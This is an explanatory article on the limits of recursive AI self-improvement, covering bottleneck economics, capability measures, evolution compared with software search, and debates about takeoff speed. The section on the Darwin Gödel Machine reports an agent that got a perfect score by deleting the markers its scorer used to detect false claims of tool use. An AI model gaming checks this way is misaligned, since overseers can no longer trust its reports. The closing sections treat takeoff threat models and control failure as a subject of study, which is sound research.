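# What limits the speed of AI self-improvement: hardware, data and research

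## The self-improvement loop and what a bottleneck is

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their own successors. AI companies already use their best models in this way. Researchers disagree about how fast the process can go. Some expect it to produce many years of progress in months. Others expect research to speed up until it is limited by something that does not speed up with it, such as the supply of computer chips or a part of the work that only people can do.

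### Good's argument and the terms that grew out of it

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That date has passed, but the argument does not depend on it.

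The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find its origin unclear, but credit Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with popularising it in 2001 and 2008, and think he plausibly coined it. Yudkowsky's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) argues that a process which is good at developing other processes, once applied to itself, should either stall or take off, and is very unlikely to progress at a human pace. More recent writers use the term more loosely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it whether people do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode, only speed up progress or fizzle out. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" refers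 to, and ties self-improvement to how well an automated signal can stand in for human judgement on a particular task.

Four separate ideas hide behind the term, and Cunningham and colleagues note that writers often run them together.

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Most technologies have one. Engineers use computers to design computers, for example, and AI has had such loops for years. In 2022, researchers used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the central operation in AI software.

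*Full automation of AI research* means that AI does the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Research could be automatable for years before it is fully automated, because companies might keep employing people due to regulation or slowness.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up even when the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stops growing. The term applies no matter who does the work.

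An *intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration large enough to compress many years of progress into a short time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the possibility as many years of progress at the current rate happening in months. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, use the term more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Nobody seems to expect a literal infinity, and according to Forethought, the equations must stop describing the world before that point.

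Fully automating AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose a company has handed all its research to AI, on a fixed stock of chips. It takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software, after which the same chips can do twice as much AI research. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months. Progress slows even though research is fully automated and each generation is better than the one before. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals are 12 months, 9 months, a little under 7 and so on. They add up to four years, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite efficiency. Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and also, as Cunningham and colleagues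 stress, on whether some other input limits the loop. Their rough estimate for 2026 is that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

Yudkowsky (2013), who defends the fast scenario, also treats the matter as one of quantities. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942 by slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. While *k* was below 1, each pull on the rod raised the neutron level, which then levelled off at a new height. At a *k* of 1.0006, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and rightly, since uranium is simple and well understood. But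 the example illustrates two possible effects of AI assistance, which may look alike at first. It could bring research to a new steady pace, even a much faster one, or it could make research keep accelerating.

The reactor also shows that a loop's strength is separate from how long each cycle takes. The reaction took minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, it would have doubled in a tenth of a second.

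### One turn of the loop

An AI model is a program that gets most of its abilities from training, in which a very large computation adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does well on many examples and practice tasks. Before a company trains a new model, its staff must decide what to change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages, and AI can contribute to each.

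Researchers first come up with ideas and rank them. AI can suggest and filter ideas, and in one early test it predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Someone then designs an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. Coding agents already do much of this. Running the experiment can mean just starting the program, but it can also involve spreading it over many machines and watching for failures. The last step is to analyze the results, which suggests the next ideas.

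The changes that survive go into a full training run, which uses many chips and a great deal of data. The company tests the finished model and uses it in the next round of research, often before releasing it to the public. For example, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading AI company reported using internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built alone.

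The loop is quicker when AI improves the software wrapped around an existing model, without training a new one, and slower when it helps design better chips, which someone then has to manufacture. Forethought calls the time for one full turn of the loop the *generation time* and notes that for many versions it could be months or years. This limits the most extreme scenario, because the four-year arithmetic above works only if later doublings take days, then seconds, then less. If a turn cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in finite time, however much each turn adds.

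Each stage uses up something. "Compute" in the table below means computation, and in practice time on chips.

| Input | What it does in the loop | How a shortage would slow the loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | Choose questions, judge results, supervise AI | Work that AI cannot do waits for a person |
| Experiment compute | Tests ideas before the final training run | Promising ideas queue for chips |
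| Training compute | Trains the new model | Better methods may need larger runs to pay off |
| Inference compute | Runs finished models, including those doing research | A capable AI researcher exists, but the company can run few copies |
| Data | Gives the model examples and practice tasks to learn from | Models stop improving where good examples run out |

The public knows little about how companies divide their resources among these inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that experiments took the rest. They found no usable figures for what companies spend on inference for research. That spending must be growing quickly, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

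### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back the whole process however much the other inputs grow. Computer scientists have a simple rule for the effect, Amdahl's law. Take a research project that lasts 100 days, of which 90 go on coding and analysis and 10 on waiting for a training run to finish. AI that makes the coding and analysis ten times faster brings the project down to 19 days, so the whole goes a little over five times faster. AI that does the same work instantly brings it down to 10 days. The whole then goes ten times faster and no more, because the 10 days of waiting are all that is left. In symbols, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

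1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster, and as *s* grows without limit this approaches 1 / (1 − *p*). The leftover share sets the ceiling. With 99% of the work instantaneous instead of 90%, the ceiling would be a hundredfold.

The same arithmetic applies inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, where total compute is the sum of what each part uses. If AI is good at improving only one part, the system's efficiency rises quickly, then levels off once the other part uses nearly all of the compute. Some parts also have little room to improve. Chip-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency, for example, can at most double its efficiency. For both reasons, an acceleration can be self-sustaining for a while and still be temporary.

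Amdahl's law is a good guide only if the share of work that AI cannot automate stays fixed, and the specialists at the workshop disagreed about whether it would. Toner and colleagues describe several views that participants held, often without noticing that others held a different one. In the Amdahl view, AI takes over coding and running experiments but cannot devise whole new research programmes or operate data centres, so the pace still depends on people. Participants who expected an explosion thought that faster research would soon make the remaining work automatable too, shrinking the share towards zero. In what the report calls the expanding-pie model, the share could instead grow, as researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Evidence may be slow to resolve the disagreement, because a bottleneck that nobody has observed may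 not exist or may not have started to slow progress.

Amdahl's law also assumes that extra coding cannot replace any of the waiting. Often it can replace some, because more careful code and better analysis might get the same answer from fewer training runs. Economists have two measures for effects like this, and most of the quantitative work on self-improvement relies on them.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 10% more researchers, changes nothing else and finds about 4% more improvements a year, the elasticity is roughly 0.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so one low elasticity reduces the strength of the whole loop. Suppose 1% better software makes models 1% more capable, but making models 1% more capable raises research output by only 0.1%. The loop then has a strength of 1 × 0.1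 = 0.1, even if the models are already very capable.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as when a laboratory that cannot get one maker's chips rents another's. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. A haulage firm with ten lorries and ten drivers gains almost nothing from ten more lorries. When the elasticity is above 1, a firm can keep growing by adding more of whichever input is plentiful. When it is below 1, the scarcer input becomes the bottleneck, and adding more of the plentiful one raises output by less and less. Amdahl's law is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero.

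AI research may contain several pairs like the lorries and drivers. Millions of AIs doing research could be the lorries, and the chips for testing their ideas could be the drivers. If so, an elasticity measured today, while AI labour is still fairly scarce, will overstate what the same improvement in AI would add later, when AI labour is abundant but chips are not.

### Two yardsticks

To say that AI progress is speeding up, one needs a measure of progress. Two are in common use.

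The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one number for each model. Epoch AI combines them because it finds that a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, after which it no longer separates the best models from the merely good. The index uses a statistical method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks.

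The index's units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one with 130. Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above its immediate predecessor and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. It leaves out abilities that no benchmark tests, and developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of models with freely downloadable weights do this more aggressively.

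METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the other measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the model may take far less. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model several times on each, and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

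Most of the tasks are in software. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, and estimated that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The error in horizon estimates has historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and it grows as the best models approach the limit of the task set. Toner and colleagues add that evaluations contain far too few "messy" tasks, those with vague goals, a lot of background to absorb or other people to deal with. A large part of research is messy in this way, so both measures probably overstate AI's ability to do research.

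The same progress also looks different on the two measures, forming a fairly straight line on the index and a steepening curve on time horizons. The essay *General capability* argues that these are essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched, and that neither measures capability itself. Forethought points out the same effect in chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A steepening curve alone is therefore not evidence of acceleration. A change of pace on the same scale is better evidence, but it doesn't show the cause, because a model's score rises in the same way whether AI did the research behind it or the company bought more chips.

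## Can software improve faster than biological evolution?

Before AI, biological evolution was the only process that had produced general intelligence, and it took hundreds of millions of years. Software seems faster because it improves noticeably from one year to the next, but the two processes are hard to measure on the same scale. Comparing them is still useful because it separates the work of producing new designs from the work of finding out which ones are better.

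### Evolution as a search

A search process produces candidates, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. In evolution, the candidates are genomes, which vary because of mutation (copying errors in DNA) and, in sexual species, recombination (the reshuffling of two parents' genes). Each genome is tested over an organism's lifetime, and the genes of organisms that leave more offspring become more common.

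Each organism gets one test, which takes a generation. The result is a single number, the count of offspring, which mixes the effects of thousands of genes with a good deal of luck. Mutations do not occur more often where they would help, and selection cannot favour a change for its future usefulness. An engineer, by contrast, can read an error message, guess the cause and repair the line at fault. Training an AI model also gets more information from each test than selection does. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the model would reduce the error.

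### How much selection can add in a generation

Biologists measure in bits how much information selection supplies. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A site in the DNA can hold any of four bases, so selection supplies two bits when it settles on one of them.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives a simple version of the argument that natural selection must be slow. Suppose two parents have 16 children, of whom two survive to reproduce. Selection has picked one in eight, which is three bits of information. He put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, since many have fewer young and real selection is far from perfect. The whole gene pool has to share that one bit, so useful mutations compete for it. An animal with a gene that gives it 50% more offspring will usually outbreed one whose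 only advantage is a gene that gives it 1% more. R. P. Worden had reached an even lower figure in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). He concluded that the information expressed in some part of a species' observable traits typically grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation.

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that limits of this kind apply only to populations that reproduce asexually. In his model, each of *G* sites in the genome has a good and a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. With mutation alone, a population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits. Two equally fit parents usually have their good versions at different sites, so some of their children inherit many from both and others inherit few. The spread in fitness among the children grows with √*G*, like the spread in the number of heads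 from *G* coin tosses. If only the fitter half survive, average fitness rises in proportion to that spread. For a genome with 100 million such sites, √*G* is 10,000, so the gain could be thousands of bits per generation. Worden replied that the model is too unrealistic to apply to any living thing, because it assumes that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the other genes.

The same point undermined Yudkowsky's own calculation that selection worth one bit per generation, set against one copying error per 100 million bases, could maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. He wrote a simulation to check this, and it did not give the expected result. The calculation had assumed that each death removes one harmful mutation. With recombination, harmful mutations pile up in some offspring, so a single death can remove many of them. He withdrew the calculation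 in an addendum, though he still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

A more general result came from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They proved that the information a population gains in one generation is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the size of the population, *C* measures how unequal its members' fitness is, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. The early limits amounted to *C* alone, so the new bound is higher by a factor of about *N*. Evolution can only approach it when selection on each site is weak. In the opposite extreme, only the carriers of one new gene reproduce, and the gene takes over in a single generation. That uses up a great deal of selection on how quickly the gene spreads, when all that matters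 in the end is whether it does, and it yields one bit per unit of *C*. Gentle selection on many sites at once can yield up to *N* bits for the same cost.

With an effective population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some of the selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains.

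So the old one-bit limit was too strict, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. But even 600 bits per generation is only 75 bytes, about one line of program code, and a human generation takes about 25 years. A programmer can type a line in under a minute, but has no assurance at that point that it is an improvement, whereas the 600 bits have already gone through natural selection.

### Brains and algorithms

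Doubling times are another way to compare the two. The brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) grew from about 450 cubic centimetres to between 1,350 and 1,500 over the past three million years, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. If they grew to 1,350, they tripled, which means they doubled about every 1.9 million years, or roughly every 75,000 generations.

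The usual equivalent for software is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running models and found a similar pace of about threefold a year, which means doubling in under eight months. Brains took three million years to triple in size, so by this arithmetic software improves three million times faster.

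It would be a mistake to take that number seriously, partly because brain volume is not the same as intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, smaller than the one the comparison starts from. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* calls it impossible to specify what small brains meant for the thinking of early hominins. Software efficiency also differs from capability. If a company can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its software is three times as efficient, but that doesn't make the model three times as clever. Some of the measured gain may not come from a stream of new ideas, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations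 that improve efficiency more as computers grow.

The long-run average also understates how fast evolution can move. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined measurements of 233 fossils covering 3.19 million years. He found two long periods in which brain size hardly changed and two in which it grew, from about 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from about 700,000 years ago. (*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* instead describes gradual growth within each species, which was faster in later ones.) Averaged over the whole span, the change was 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich infers a rate of about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, over a thousand times higher.

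If brains had changed at that rate in a single direction, the entire increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. No population is likely to have sustained that rate, since larger brains need more energy and the useful variation would have run short. But the figure suggests that the slow average mostly reflects how rarely selection continued in the same direction, rather than evolution's top speed.

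Technology shows the same pattern. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts such as arrowheads, pots and houses with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Both rates fall as the time span grows, because a long span averages over pauses and reversals, so a few years of change in software can't be compared directly with three million years of change in skulls. Over equal spans, artefacts still changed faster. In one year, a typical artefact's dimensions changed by about 2.2% and a typical animal's by 1.4%. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42% and 6%, which in Perreault's units is a rate almost six times higher.

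Software surely changes faster than pottery, so six is no better an estimate for AI than three million. But Perreault's reasons for expecting culture to change faster than biology also apply to software. People change their tools on purpose, and they pass the changes on to anyone, not only their children. The second advantage is especially large for software, because a company can install an improvement on all its machines on the same day.

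### How much searching evolution did

Doubling times don't account for the resources each process used. Evolution ran an enormous number of tests in parallel in the real world, and nobody had to fund them.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of this search in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. The estimate covers the roughly one billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, since the first animals with nerve cells. Cotra assumed that for most of that time the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons, whose nervous system does the equivalent of about 10⁴ arithmetic operations per second. About 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any one time. Multiplying the three numbers gives on the order of 10⁴¹ operations.

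The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest AI training runs at just over 10²⁶ operations. Evolution's total is about a thousand trillion times larger. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, and even if that continued, a single run would need more than 20 years to match evolution's total. Cotra gave this estimate only 10% of the weight in the final forecast. It works best as a rough upper bound, because engineers can aim directly at intelligence and should therefore need less searching than evolution, which had no such aim.

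In one respect, however, the figure is too low, because it counts only activity in nervous systems. The physical world supplied the worms' soil, food and predators. Anyone repeating the search on computers would have to simulate these too, in enough detail that the creatures that did well were the ones worth keeping. This could take far more computation than simulating the worms. The alternative, which AI developers use in practice, is to find a test that needs less computation but still picks out the right candidates.

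### Programs that improve by mutation and selection

Programmers have used artificial evolution since the 1960s. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes random changes to them, scores the results and breeds from the best. Hledík and colleagues note that the natural measure of the work involved is the number of times the program has to score a candidate, and that their speed limit rises in proportion to this number. They add that selecting too strictly brings faster gains at first but can slow later ones by using up the diversity they depend on.

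Recent systems replace the random changes with changes proposed by a language model, which is trained on a large amount of code and can make informed guesses about what might help. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate automatically. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far, gives them to a Gemini model with their scores, and prompts it for changes. It then runs the new versions and adds the good ones to its database.

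AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. It also sped up one of the central operations in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The second result is literally recursive self-improvement, since a Gemini model helped make the training of Gemini models faster, but a 1% saving does little to speed up the next round.

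Informed guesses greatly reduce the number of tests. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of the same kind, needed millions of samples from its language model, and each candidate had to be scored within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of samples. This let DeepMind take on problems where scoring a single candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of computing time. A language model writes a candidate in minutes at most, so testing uses nearly all of the computing time on such problems, although the work can be spread over many machines. Where a test takes only a second, as with some mathematical puzzles, the language model uses most of the computing time.

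The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published the same month, comes closer to Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the Darwin version uses tests instead. The candidates are coding agents, each made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. An agent reads the record of its own failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own software. The language model stays the same.

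After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. The agents had, for example, given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. The system keeps nearly all working agents in an archive, including mediocre ones, and can use any of them as the parent of a new agent. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse, which fits the warning about lost diversity.

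The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, or roughly four hours and $275 per round. An existing agent produces a new one by doing a single programming job on its own code, but the new agent must then do dozens of similar jobs to show whether it is better. To save money, the designers tried each agent on ten problems first and gave larger sets, of up to 200, only to those that did well. This makes the scores of weaker agents less reliable.

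Later work has tried to get more out of each test. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (October 2025) judges an agent by the scores of all its descendants, because an agent's own score is often a poor guide to how good they will be. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine by some of the same researchers, also lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents, though it still needs a score for every new version. This allows self-improvement in areas other than coding, such as reviewing papers, where getting better at the task does not automatically make an agent better at modifying itself.

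A test that is easy to run can still be a poor measure of performance. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming that they had run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect these claims. Biological evolution also exploits loopholes, but animals cannot rewrite the test they have to pass.

The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in two weeks, while 80 human generations take about 2,000 years. It was this fast because its candidates were small pieces of software that a computer could score in hours. A change to how a large model is trained is much harder to judge. Researchers can test it on a small model first, but the result may not hold at full size. A full-size training run can take months, which is about as long as a mouse generation.

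## What takeoff arguments from evolution assume

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff often cite human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, and their brains still have similar layouts, but only humans have built cities and landed on the Moon. They argue that if a modest change in brains brought such a large gain in power, a modest change in software might do the same. Whether it would depends on what caused the gain and whether the same cause operates in AI development.

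### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* contains the fullest version of the argument. In it, Yudkowsky asks how much intelligence increased with each further period of selection. If returns had diminished steeply, each improvement should have taken far longer than the one before, but he sees no sign of this. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans.

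Those points on the record are arbitrary, as Yudkowsky admits, and nobody can measure how much intelligence hominins gained between them, so he adds an argument based on energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could go to the immune system instead. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking were of little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere. Hominin brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in the brain's design made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can raise total spending on lighting because people light more rooms.

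A critic could answer that selection for intelligence became much stronger as hominins competed more with their wits, and that this extra pressure hid the diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies with the mathematics of how genes spread. A mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage *s* in number of offspring has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about

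2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations, where *N* is the size of the population. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If the typical improvement had brought only 0.3%, the chance would have been 0.6% and the time 8,750 generations. The advantage per mutation cannot have fallen very far, or brains would have almost stopped evolving. But *s* measures offspring, not intelligence. If hominins chose mates for being slightly cleverer than their rivals, tiny gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in offspring, and Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his case.

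The last step goes from evolution to self-improvement. Natural selection worked on brains from outside, and its strength did not depend on how clever the brains were. People later gained a great deal from farming, science and computers, but could not reinvest any of it in faster neurons or a better cortex. An AI could. Suppose that intelligence *I* rises in proportion to the total work of selection or design that has gone into it, as the fossil record very roughly suggests, and that an AI's power to redesign itself is proportional to its intelligence. Then

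d*I*/d*t* = *aI*

and the AI's intelligence grows exponentially with no outside help. The fossil record gives no value for *a*, however, so it cannot tell a doubling time of a week from one of a decade. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff partly for a separate reason, which is that the human mind looks like a poor design with much room for improvement. Most people, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

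### Hanson's reply: culture did most of the work

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that better brains explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He debated this with Yudkowsky at a trading firm, in an event transcribed as *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. Yudkowsky compared chimpanzees to a phone number with one wrong digit, since dialling 90% of a number correctly does not get you 90% of the person. Hanson thought the difference was mostly social, because human ancestors had evolved the instincts to work together. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, nobody can raise chimpanzees to be scientists. Hanson answered that most animals cannot be raised to do anything in human society, and that a tame chimpanzee could fill many jobs, even in a laboratory. Yudkowsky asked whether it could make discoveries, but the conversation moved on before Hanson gave a real answer.

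Hanson argued more broadly that innovation usually comes from many small pieces of knowledge and rarely from one great insight. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. It improved for a while and then stalled, and Lenat and Hanson concluded that this was because it had too little knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Lenat then spent years giving knowledge to another system, Cyc, which did not take off either. Today's language models partly support Hanson, since much of their ability comes from an enormous quantity of human writing. But they also needed a learning method that could absorb it, which Cyc lacked.

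According to Hanson's blog post *Debating Yudkowsky*, the debate was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson was not arguing that AI progress must be slow, and he told the audience that the main disagreement was about how local the change would be at the start, not how fast it might eventually become.

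Some scholars of human evolution give culture even more of the credit. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) attribute human brilliance to the sharing of information in communities over generations, not to innate brainpower. Vinding (2020) describes a timeline that fits this view in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. The great leap has unfolded gradually since the first humans appeared and has sped up in recent centuries, rather than coming shortly after the split from chimpanzees, although early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics and science as people have now.

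Human power seems to have needed both brains and culture, so there may be no good way to divide the credit. Yudkowsky imagines a device that transfers skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, and expects that chimpanzees would still never understand linear algebra. But culture does weaken the argument from energy. Larger brains may have been worth the energy they used because there was more and more to learn from other people. In that case, the fossil record shows the returns to brainpower in a society that was accumulating knowledge, and the returns could be much lower for a mind improving only itself.

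If the ability to pass on knowledge was a threshold, AI also cannot gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky calls such changes one-time gains and argues both for and against large gains beyond them. People may be only just over the threshold, since they pass on skills slowly and imperfectly through speech, while an AI could copy a complete skill. But going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect. The printing press suggests that later improvements can still be valuable, because it came long after speech and writing and seems to have brought larger gains than either. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the big thresholds. His doubt is reasonable, but it is a guess about thresholds nobody has seen, and the comparison with chimpanzees adds little support to it.

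### Christiano's objection: evolution was not trying

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) accepts that the human takeoff was abrupt, but explains it in a way that would not apply to AI. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. He argues that evolution was therefore not selecting for these abilities, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them could have gone unused for millions of years. Evolution could not select for the benefits that culture would bring to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain hardly anything by passing on what they know. Once selection did begin to favour such abilities, progress looked sudden.

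AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should pick up each simple improvement as it becomes available. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, then, someone will have built one that is slightly worse. Christiano's conclusion is more about how smooth takeoff will be than how long it will take. He expects a smooth takeoff that is still much faster than mainstream forecasts predict.

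Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, named this the "changing selection pressures" argument and examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). The argument assumes that animals could have evolved culture fairly easily if selection had favoured it, and that people will not overlook equally simple improvements to AI. Ngo gave these assumptions probabilities of 50% and 30%, so the chance that both hold is 15% if they are independent. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considered the whole discussion speculative.

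He doubts that animals could easily have evolved culture, because culture may become useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives about ten transmissions on average. At 95%, it survives about 20. So a small gain in accuracy doubles the time a group has to build on a skill before losing it, even if selection for accuracy has been steady. Similarly, halving an AI agent's error rate per step doubles the average number of steps it completes before making an error, so steady progress in reliability can produce sudden progress in what the agent is useful for.

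Ngo still put the most confidence, 45%, in Christiano's account. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and the listener needs some reason to trust what it hears, so it is hard for selection to get culture started. Ngo gave 40% to the view that culture was of little use until animals had other skills, and 15% to the view that it required complex adaptations built on earlier ones. The latter two views would both be evidence for a faster takeoff, since an AI might also gain an important ability quickly once it had the prerequisites.

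Developers may be less different from evolution than Christiano assumes. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early ones. If compute grows during such a delay, the overlooked idea can bring a larger jump when someone finally tries it. Ngo also thinks that developers may be unable to train directly for the abilities they want. They may instead train for whatever is easy to measure and hope that the other abilities follow. Those abilities could then appear as unexpectedly as human culture did.

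Far more people work on AI now than in 2020, so a simple idea is less likely to go unused for decades. But benchmarks still measure coding much better than the messy parts of research, such as choosing a question. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for coding, where developers can see each small gain, than for research judgement.

### Pope's objection: most learning died with the learner

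In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further and rejects the analogy altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities that would cause methods for controlling AI to fail. Pope thinks human progress jumped because nearly everything that brains learned had previously been lost.

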